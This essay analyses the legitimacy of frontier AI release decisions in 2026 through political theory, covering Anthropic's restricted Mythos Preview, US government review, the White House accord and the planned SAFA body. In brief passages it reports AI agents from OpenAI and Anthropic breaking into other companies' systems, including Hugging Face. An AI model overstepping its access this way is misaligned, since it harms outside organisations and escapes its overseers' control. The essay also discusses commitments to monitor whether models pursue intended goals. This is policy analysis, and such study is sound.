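# Input, throughput and output legitimacy in industry decisions to release frontier AI

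## The three standards of legitimacy and what a release decision is

A release decision is a developer's choice to publish an AI model, restrict it to certain users, delay it or withhold it. The developer also chooses whether to keep the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, on its own servers and sell access, or to let the public download them. Decisions about a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, can affect people who have never dealt with the developer. Political scientists judge decisions of this kind by who takes part (input legitimacy), how the deciding body goes about its work (throughput legitimacy) and what the decisions achieve (output legitimacy).

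By early 2026, the American company Anthropic had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The model was a hard case because that skill is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

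Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the company's choice public on 7 April. The company did not plan a general release. It would give access to the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

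Every option had a drawback. Publishing the model would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place for another model to find. Restricting it meant one firm chose which defenders got access first. What could give a company, or a group of companies, the right to make such a choice for everybody else?

### By the people, for the people, with the people

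The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew the basic distinction in 1970 and developed it in the book *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf 1999). *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) gives a compact statement of it, starting from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people, for the people. On this account, an argument for legitimacy has to show that people have a moral duty to obey a collective decision even when it goes against what they want.

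Under the input argument, government by the people, decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind, who then have reason to comply because the rules are in some sense their own. Under the output argument, government for the people, decisions should serve the common interest, and people have reason to obey because public authority can solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Scharpf's output standard also has a negative half, which requires safeguards such as individual rights and independent courts to stop office holders from using their power for themselves and their clients. A developer that defends its release decisions by their results would therefore have to show both that the decisions prevent harm and that something stops the developer from skewing them to its commercial advantage.

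Both terms came from systems theory. In 1965, David Easton described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support and produces decisions, but he left what happens in between largely unexplained. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, a 2010 working paper, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt set out to fill that gap with the idea of throughput. A few scholars, mostly in and around Germany, had used the word before her, in one case for private governance. Schmidt added governing *with* the people to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people.

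The abstract of the working paper lists four components, but Schmidt's 2013 journal article of the same title has five: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Efficacy is whether the procedures work and the rules are adequate to the task. A unanimity rule counts against it because a single member state can block a treaty. Accountability means that decision-makers answer for what they decide. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, divide it into giving information, discussing that information, and facing possible rewards or sanctions. Transparency means that citizens have access to information about the process and that decisions are public. Schmidt does not treat it as a substitute for accountability, which also requires a particular forum to scrutinise decision-makers, as the European Parliament does with the European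 Commission. She treats inclusiveness and openness together, as a matter of how much access organised groups have to the process and whether business has more than unions or public interest organisations.

Efficacy should stay on the list for frontier AI, although Schmidt and Wood set it aside as mainly technical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) forecasts that many other companies will have models of the same class within six to twelve months. A review panel that took a year to reach a decision could be fully open and accountable, and its decision could still come too late to matter.

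Process needs its own standard because bad process can discredit an institution and obscure its good results. One of Schmidt's examples is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, where a commissioner signed a large contract for her own dentist to do research on HIV. The scandal badly damaged the Commission's standing and obscured its achievements, including successful negotiations in the run-up to the euro. Schmidt also holds that good process cannot substitute for input or output legitimacy.

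It was natural for the distinction between these standards to arise in the study of the European Union. The Union has real power, since its rules bind hundreds of millions of people and member states can hardly ever reverse its decisions. But its elections are weak. Many voters abstain, those who turn out vote largely on national issues, and there is no European government for them to vote out. Scharpf concluded that the case for the Union had to rest mostly on results, because it lacked both an elected government and the shared identity that makes people accept being outvoted. In a working national democracy the three standards tend to be met together, so nobody needs to separate them, but scholars of the Union had to ask what legitimacy is left when one is mostly missing.

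That makes the scheme useful for industry bodies, which have no voters, but it should be applied with care. In *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, Scharpf (2007) conceded that readers may have found his earlier normative arguments somewhat inconclusive. He blamed a common habit in the literature of looking only at the European level and so applying criteria that belong to the nation state. The temptation to apply those criteria is greater with companies. An association of AI developers rests on contracts between firms, not on treaties between elected governments as the Union does.

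### A right to decide and a belief in that right

The word "legitimacy" has two meanings that are often confused. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Disputes over the World Trade Organization's legitimacy are usually about whether it has that right, not whether people believe it does. The sociological meaning goes back to Max Weber, who used it to explain why social orders that people have faith in are more stable than those that rest on habit or self-interest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010).

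The reception of Mythos Preview gives a small example of how acceptance differs from legitimacy. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, wrote of the restriction, "I can live with that." He found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Such acceptance makes a policy easier to sustain, but Willison was accepting one decision on its merits. Buchanan and Keohane tie legitimacy to "content-independent" reasons, which are reasons to go along with a rule whether or not one thinks it is a good one. A restriction that Willison thought foolish would test whether he had such reasons. If he had no reason to respect it, then Anthropic had persuaded him about Mythos Preview but had not acquired any authority over him.

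So a good decision can come from someone who isn't entitled to make it. Conversely, Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree too much about what justice requires and because progress towards justice needs working institutions in the meantime. Someone who judges an institution legitimate but flawed has reason to press for reform rather than abolition.

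Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states set it up by recognised legal procedures, partly because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. The gap between legality and legitimacy is wider for a private company. A firm is ordinarily free not to sell a product, so it may decide what to do with its model, but this does not settle whether anyone else ought to defer to its judgement about what is safe for them.

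*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses legitimacy only in the sociological sense, as a matter of public belief, and argues that publics do not grant authority to a system merely because it performs well. Social media gave people far more reach than they had before, but people still revolted over who had authorised a handful of firms to set the rules of speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on content. In Abiri's view, such procedures can justify how a firm uses its power but cannot explain why the firm should hold it. If he is right, better safety tests and paperwork would not be enough to make the public regard a developer's decisions as rightful. A theory of public belief cannot settle whether they could make those decisions rightful in fact.

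### Why a private decision raises the question

A sceptic could say that none of these terms apply, because Anthropic doesn't tax or jail anyone. It made a product and chose its customers, as any business does.

In *Institutional Legitimacy*, the philosopher Adams applies the question of legitimacy to every institution, including private ones, but lets the standards vary with what the institution does. A state and a social club both need to be legitimate, but the club has to meet a much lower standard. Adams uses legitimacy to mean only the right to function without coercive interference. It therefore matters whether a company is carrying on its business or settling questions of public safety for others, because it could have the right to do the first without any right to do the second.

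In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. Private companies can both exercise power and govern. Lazar argues that when they do, they must meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority, and the people they govern must be able to tell that they meet them.

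Release decisions closely fit the description of power. A company's terms of use bind its customers, but a release can also harm people who never agreed to those terms and may never have heard of the model, such as a patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack that used a flaw the model found. Anthropic estimated in June that for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Scharpf worried about a similar problem between states. Interest rates set by the German central bank could put people in France out of work, though no one there had authorised the decision. He thought such spillovers undermined democratic legitimacy because the people who decide are no longer the people who bear the consequences.

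Some releases are also final. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch how customers use it, add safeguards, narrow access or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to machines it does not control, and it cannot get the copies back. If a dangerous ability comes to light a month later, the developer can fix only its next model. Hosted access can also cause irreversible harm, for example when an attacker uses the model to steal data. Withholding is usually easier to undo. Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners in April, added about 150 organisations in June, and in October opened a programme with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. Defenders who waited six months for access still lost that time.

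Irreversibility also limits accountability after a release. Voters tolerate a good deal of discretion in governments because they can vote them out later and the next government can repeal the law. No one can recall model weights once they are published, so participation and scrutiny can affect such a release only if they come before it.

The question of legitimacy becomes more pressing when companies act together, because a common rule constrains firms that might have chosen otherwise and leaves users with fewer alternatives. Anthropic suggested in April that large cybersecurity projects might belong in an independent body that brings together the private and public sectors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

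*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines the legitimacy of the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol, a widely used format for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The foundation makes no release decisions, but its members include frontier developers. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, form its top membership tier, which the charter caps at eight, and each appoints a member of the governing board. Members in the next tier share one seat, and those below have none. The wider community has no way to remove the leaders. Bucknall and colleagues do not allege that anyone has abused this power. They criticise who takes part and who answers to whom, which are matters of input and throughput legitimacy, and their criticism would apply even if the protocol worked perfectly.

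### The standards applied to Mythos Preview

For each standard, we can ask what to look for in Anthropic's decision, what the company has reported, and what is still missing.

| Standard | What to look for | What Anthropic has reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A part in the decision for the people it affects, or for their representatives | Discussions with US government officials | Any vote or mandate, and any voice for people outside the United States |
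| Throughput | Efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness, openness to consultation | Reasons for the decision, a system card, tests by outside groups, a promise to report within 90 days | An outside forum with the power to reverse the decision |
| Output | Results that serve the people affected, and a check on self-interest | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners within about two months | Evidence of attacks prevented, and a comparison with other ways of releasing the model |

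The input row is the weakest. The partners should not count as participants on the public's behalf, since Anthropic chose them and they received a benefit. The US officials are indirectly accountable to American voters, but the organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, and the software in question runs nearly everywhere. Anthropic does better on throughput, especially on transparency, because it published a long account of the dangers of a product it is not selling, which few companies do.

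The output row looks strongest but needs the most care to interpret. Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found also doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. A wider release might have led to more repairs, more attacks, or both.

Thinkers who take these gaps seriously disagree about which of them matter. One view is that preventing a catastrophe is justification enough, and another is that no one may impose such decisions on a public that has had no say. A third is that a fair and open process matters most, and a fourth is that a private body may decide as long as a public authority supervises it.

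## Who decides on frontier releases in late 2026

Four ways of deciding on frontier releases appeared in the United States during 2026, and none has replaced the others. Anthropic restricted its own model in April. In the summer, the federal government made Anthropic switch models off, and OpenAI launched a model in stages under government review. In September, six companies signed a joint pledge at the White House, though three of them were already planning their own standards body.

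### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, developers did not have to show a model to anyone before release under any federal rule. Joe Biden's executive order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

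Anthropic needed no approval from the US officials it had talked to. It decided on its own not to offer the model generally, and it alone chose which organisations to admit to Project Glasswing and when to admit more. The decision did not bind other developers, so one with an equally capable model could have published it the next day.

### The government steps in

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back a form of pre-release review. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The NSA's director would decide which models the review covers, using classified tests. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,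 or permitting requirement".

Officials had about two months to write the framework, but they acted before it was ready. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a critical commentary from early August by the consultant De Mooy (2026), lists what happened in the meantime. An export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for nineteen days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only to selected users during a two-week gated rollout. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

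The shutdown took away models already in use. Universities, health systems and banks had built services on frontier models, and Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their supplier. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and for decades the US government has published the thresholds at which they apply, such as encryption key length or chip performance. According to De Mooy, it published neither criteria for the shutdown nor a defined path to reinstatement.

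The GPT-5.6 rollout left different questions open. Nobody outside the process could say when the thirty-day period had started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen if it ended before the government had reached a view.

In late June, Jacob Helberg, a senior official, gave a reason for the general policy at an event for Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI. He said that worries about infrastructure and cybersecurity had led the government to manage the release of the most advanced models carefully, so that friendly countries would not come under attack. He did not answer questions about Anthropic, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

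The two cases have different legal bases. An executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces a power that Congress has already granted. Export-control law grants such a power, so the government could compel Anthropic. No comparable power supports the voluntary review. De Mooy thinks the review relied on government pressure and on the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

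The public has seen little of the review. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. By early August the White House was saying it would keep the finished framework secret. In September a coalition of organisations asked it to reconsider. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress, who were trying to write rules for frontier AI into law, needed to see the framework to do so.

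### Six companies sign an accord

By September the administration was also under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump held a closed-door lunch with technology executives and came out with a signed agreement, which he likened to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

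The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia is best known for the chips other companies use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Each company made four commitments, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes in most detail:

- It will adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the goals its developers intended.
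- It will give its own oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- It will have independent auditors assess its models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes their task as checking whether the systems work as their designers intended.
- It will have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on how the controls are going.

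The White House announced no penalty for breaking these commitments and named no one to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch bad actors, which is different from checking whether developers keep their commitments. The agreement's text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, described the agreement as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

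Two of the commitments depend on managers listening to their safety staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will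 aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. Each company hires its own auditor. As reported, none of the commitments makes a release depend on the auditor's findings, so a company could release a model after a bad audit without breaking the accord.

### Three companies plan a body of their own

Rival developers were already cooperating in 2023, when Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety research and shared good practice. The forum has no power over its members' releases.

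In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal, that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. It would need a lot of money for staff and computing, and he expected most of that to come from the industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

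The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint AI standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the companies would set up the body, called SAFA, without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

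The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly questioned new AI regulation. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

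That last detail comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the September reporting. According to the summary, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what the companies must do to honour their existing voluntary safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The certification role overlaps with the White House accord, whose signatories must hire auditors by 31 December, possibly before SAFA exists to certify any.

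In September, the working group had still not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, who could join, or what would count as a frontier model. CAISI already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, but the group had not agreed how the two bodies would divide the work. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to be left out of the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

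Enforcement was also unresolved. A private standards body can block a release if its members have agreed in advance to obey it, or if a law or a major customer requires its approval. The companies have not described any such arrangement for SAFA.

The people under discussion to lead it came from both parties and from in or around the industry. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul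 Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet formally approached some of these people.

Competitors objected to the plan before it had a name. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. He had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Others in the industry worried that developers of open models would have no part in writing standards that might later bind them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern.

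SAFA remains a plan. As of 6 December 2026 there was no public sign of a charter, an appointment or a launch.

### Who can stop a release

Today, only the developer and the federal government can stop a frontier release. A developer can withhold its own model but has no say over a competitor's. In the summer, the government showed that it could use export-control law to take the models of an American company, Anthropic, out of service. This worked because customers reached the models through Anthropic. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to the company would not have switched off the copies.

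Under its text, the government's thirty-day review cannot stop a release because a company can decline to take part, but in practice it may be able to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. No developer is publicly known to have tested this by refusing the review and releasing a model anyway.

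Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the first week of December. It is one of three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and in September Trump still opposed federal legislation.

The Frontier Model Forum, the accord and SAFA cannot stop a release. Their members could agree to hold a model back, but each would be acting on its own authority. Governments outside the United States have no formal role in any of the four arrangements, although 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI.

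| Arrangement | Who has a say | What is published | Who can overrule | What result is claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company decides (Mythos Preview, April) | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | Its reasons, a system card, counts of flaws found | The federal government, where it has a legal power such as export control | Defenders repair flaws before attackers have similar models |
| Government intervenes (Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, summer) | The White House, the NSA-led group and other agencies | The executive order, but not the review framework or the criteria for access | Courts and Congress in principle; no published route of appeal for developers | Protection of infrastructure and of friendly countries from attack |
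| Companies pledge jointly (White House accord, September) | Six companies and the White House | The one-page text and the deadlines | Nobody under the accord; each company keeps its own decision | Models that work as intended and do not break into other systems |
| Companies build a common body (SAFA, planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | No charter; OpenAI has confirmed the joint work | Undecided | Common standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |

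## The case that preventing catastrophe is enough

None of these four arrangements gives the public a vote. Someone who judges decisions by their output may not object to that. If a group of developers can keep a model from helping an attacker shut down hospitals, the argument goes, people have reason to accept the group's decisions, no matter who chose the group. In this simple form, the argument would also justify accepting the decisions of any strongman who promised safety. Its defenders need to explain how good results could create a duty to comply, and what a group can do that a careful company cannot do alone.

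### Doing better by following

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority serves people by helping them act on reasons they already have. The central test is whether someone would act more in line with those reasons by trying to follow the authority than by not trying. A patient who wants to get well usually does better by following a competent doctor. But if she recalculates every dose herself, she will bring back the mistakes the doctor could have spared her. For Raz, the authority's judgement therefore replaces her own on that question, rather than being one more opinion for her to weigh.

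A second condition limits the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would not meet this condition, but judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon seems to meet it easily.

A small developer already has a strong reason not to cause mass harm. Suppose a consortium has better tests and would catch dangerous models that the developer would miss. The developer could then better avoid causing such harm by obeying the consortium. On Raz's account, this gives the consortium authority over the developer, even though nobody voted for the consortium and the developer may never have agreed to its rules.

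The resulting authority holds over some people and not others. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the government on drug safety. SAFA might likewise have authority over a start-up that employs no biologists, but not over a laboratory whose evaluators are better than its own. The test also applies only to those who receive instructions. A hospital patient receives no order when a consortium clears a model, so Raz can explain why a developer should respect a hold but not why the patient should put up with the consequences of a wrong clearance. A power to impose duties also does not include a right to enforce them by coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a separate aspect of political authority.

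*The Service Conception* discusses a possible further condition, that the people subject to an authority reliably believe it meets the other conditions. An industry body would find this hard to satisfy. A developer inside the consortium could look at its record of tests and mistakes, but an outsider with only the consortium's word could not form a reliable belief about it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* goes further, denying that Raz's test captures when a democratic authority is legitimate. This is one form of the objection that expertise gives no right to rule.

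### Five developers and one dangerous model

Raz's test may not favour whoever knows most. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue for common rules on grounds that hold even if no member of the group knows more than the others. They imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects everyone. If they judge separately, the most optimistic agent decides for all of them.

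Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous skill, and releasing any of these models would do more harm than good. Each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, and their mistakes are independent. If each may release on its own judgement, all five hold back with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases. In general, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each developer's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of developers.

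Under majority rule, at least three of the five developers have to make the same mistake. The chances of exactly three, four and five mistakes are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%. They add up to about 0.9%, down from 41%, even though each developer is as fallible as before.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) starts from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to release a model should consider that it may have overestimated the value of releasing it.

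In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, p depends on how bad the step is. Each agent sees the true value of the step plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one agent misjudges it 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. If the true value is −3, that chance is less than 1% even with five agents, because errors that large are rare. So the argument is strongest for releases that are moderately harmful and hard to judge. It is weaker for an obvious catastrophe, unless developers are so unfamiliar with the danger that their errors are much larger than the model assumes.

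Agents can also reduce the problem without forming a group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each agent should be if it cannot talk to the others, assuming that true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. A developer that knows several rivals have similar models could therefore already raise its own threshold for release without a standards body. But it would have to guess how many rivals there are and trust them to do the same.

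Another of their rules, which is deliberately arbitrary, lets only the tallest agent decide. It does nearly as well in their model as the calculated thresholds, because it reduces five judgements to one. In the example above, it would cut the risk from 41% to 10%. A federal agency, a court or a panel of scientists could also make the single decision. The curse is a good reason to have one decision for everybody, but it isn't a reason for developers in particular to make it.

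### When the vote does not help

The fall to 0.9% depends on the developers making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they are all wrong together, and the dangerous skill gets out 10% of the time under either rule. If they share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, separate decisions fail about 25% of the time and majority rule about 5%, which is still a large improvement but well above 0.9%.

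This is awkward for SAFA, which would write common benchmarks. A shared benchmark makes results comparable and raises the standard of the weakest tester, but it also gives every tester the same blind spot. A consortium that wanted several independent opinions would have to let its members, or outside evaluators, test in different ways before they compared results.

A vote among some of the developers reduces the risk much less than a vote among all of them. If three of the five agree to be bound by their majority vote, the group wrongly clears the model 2.8% of the time, but each of the two outsiders still has a 10% chance of error. The skill then gets out 21% of the time, about half as often as with no group. The two outsiders account for most of the remaining risk, so a consortium of the most careful companies could still leave the public exposed even if it did excellent work.

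Veto rights create the opposite problem, because one mistaken member can block a safe and useful model. Suppose release needs the consent of all five members, and each independently objects to such a model 10% of the time. The group will then withhold it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. Withholding a safe model can also lead to deaths, if defenders would have used it to repair a hospital's software. A body that counts only the disasters it might have allowed will overlook this harm and find unanimity attractive.

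All of these figures assume that the agents care only about the common good, but developers also care about revenue. Each gains from releasing its own model and from delaying a rival's, so a vote on a competitor's product could go wrong for reasons other than honest error. The choice of voters adds a subtler bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents cannot take a step because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among frontier developers therefore leaves out the people who judged frontier models too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the case for a vote among everyone affected, but do not settle it.

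Another objection to a rule against acting alone is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have done well in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that a bias towards acting alone partly corrected for this. Their reply works well for commercial AI, because companies racing for customers already lean towards release and have little excess caution to correct.

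### Making a promise stick

A vote among developers solves the unilateralist's curse only if the losers abide by it. A developer might agree to majority rule when it has nothing to release and regret it later when it has a model worth billions. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, addresses a similar weakness in elected governments as part of his defense of unelected regulators.

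The older defence of independent regulators was that they are experts and politicians are not. Majone thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts for the rest. He argues that the main reason to delegate to regulators today is to make promises credible. An elected government holds office for a few years, so it gains little from policies whose benefits come after the next election. It also cannot bind its successor, and everyone knows the successor may abandon those policies.

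Once a utility has built a power network, it cannot move it elsewhere, so politicians can please voters by forcing prices below the company's long-run costs. A company that expects this will invest too little. According to one historical account that Majone cites, nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to stop cities from imposing rules that would discourage investment. The commissions could more credibly promise not to impose such rules because they were less tempted than the cities to break that promise.

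Majone's example of pollution is closer to AI. If several countries agree to fine polluters heavily but each enforces the rule at home, national regulators will be tempted to treat their own firms leniently. Supervision from above the national level makes the agreement more credible. A developer that judges its own models has the same temptation, and a common body with its own testers could reduce it. This is a better argument for SAFA than superior knowledge would be, because the company that trained a new model usually knows it best.

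The argument carries over only in part, though. Elected legislatures usually create Majone's agencies by statute, whereas no legislature has delegated anything to SAFA. Majone also wants to match the agencies' independence with stronger accountability, and he warns that agents may not share the aims of those who delegate power to them. More seriously, independence from voters is useful only if the regulator is also independent of whoever profits from weak rules. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control SAFA, their promise would stop any one of them from relaxing a standard alone, but all three could relax it together whenever they found it expensive.

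The chapter *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* finds that such institutions fit badly with the idea of democracy as rule by elected majorities, but much better with the idea that democracy needs institutions to watch the powerful. An industry body could claim to be a watchdog of this kind if it restrained its own founders, but not if it mainly restrained their competitors.

### Safety first in an emergency

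*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) distinguishes two levels of legitimacy in its argument about emergencies. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that people find acceptable, which today usually means holding elections and respecting individual rights.

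In good times a government can provide safety and also respect democracy and rights. When these conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because democracy and rights cannot last long without it. He adds that people have always needed protection, while their other standards for an acceptable government have changed. They once cared more about a ruler's family or religion than about elections. Democracies already act on this priority. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War, and many elected governments postponed elections and restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Few people concluded that those governments had lost the right to rule.

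Mittiga intends this as a warning that governments should prevent the emergencies that would justify authoritarian power, and he thinks climate change may soon become one. He distinguishes an emergency of effects, in which the harm has arrived, from an emergency of action, in which the last chance to prevent the harm is running out. Frontier releases can create the second kind. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that makes it easy to produce a pathogen, a body that waits for proof of harm will be too late to stop the release.

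Mittiga does not hold that prevention is always enough. He argues that a government loses its legitimacy if it fails to deal with climate change, however democratic it is, but that dealing with climate change does not by itself make a government legitimate while democratic means remain workable. Safety can replace participation only when a government cannot provide both. He borrows further limits from just war theory. Emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires.

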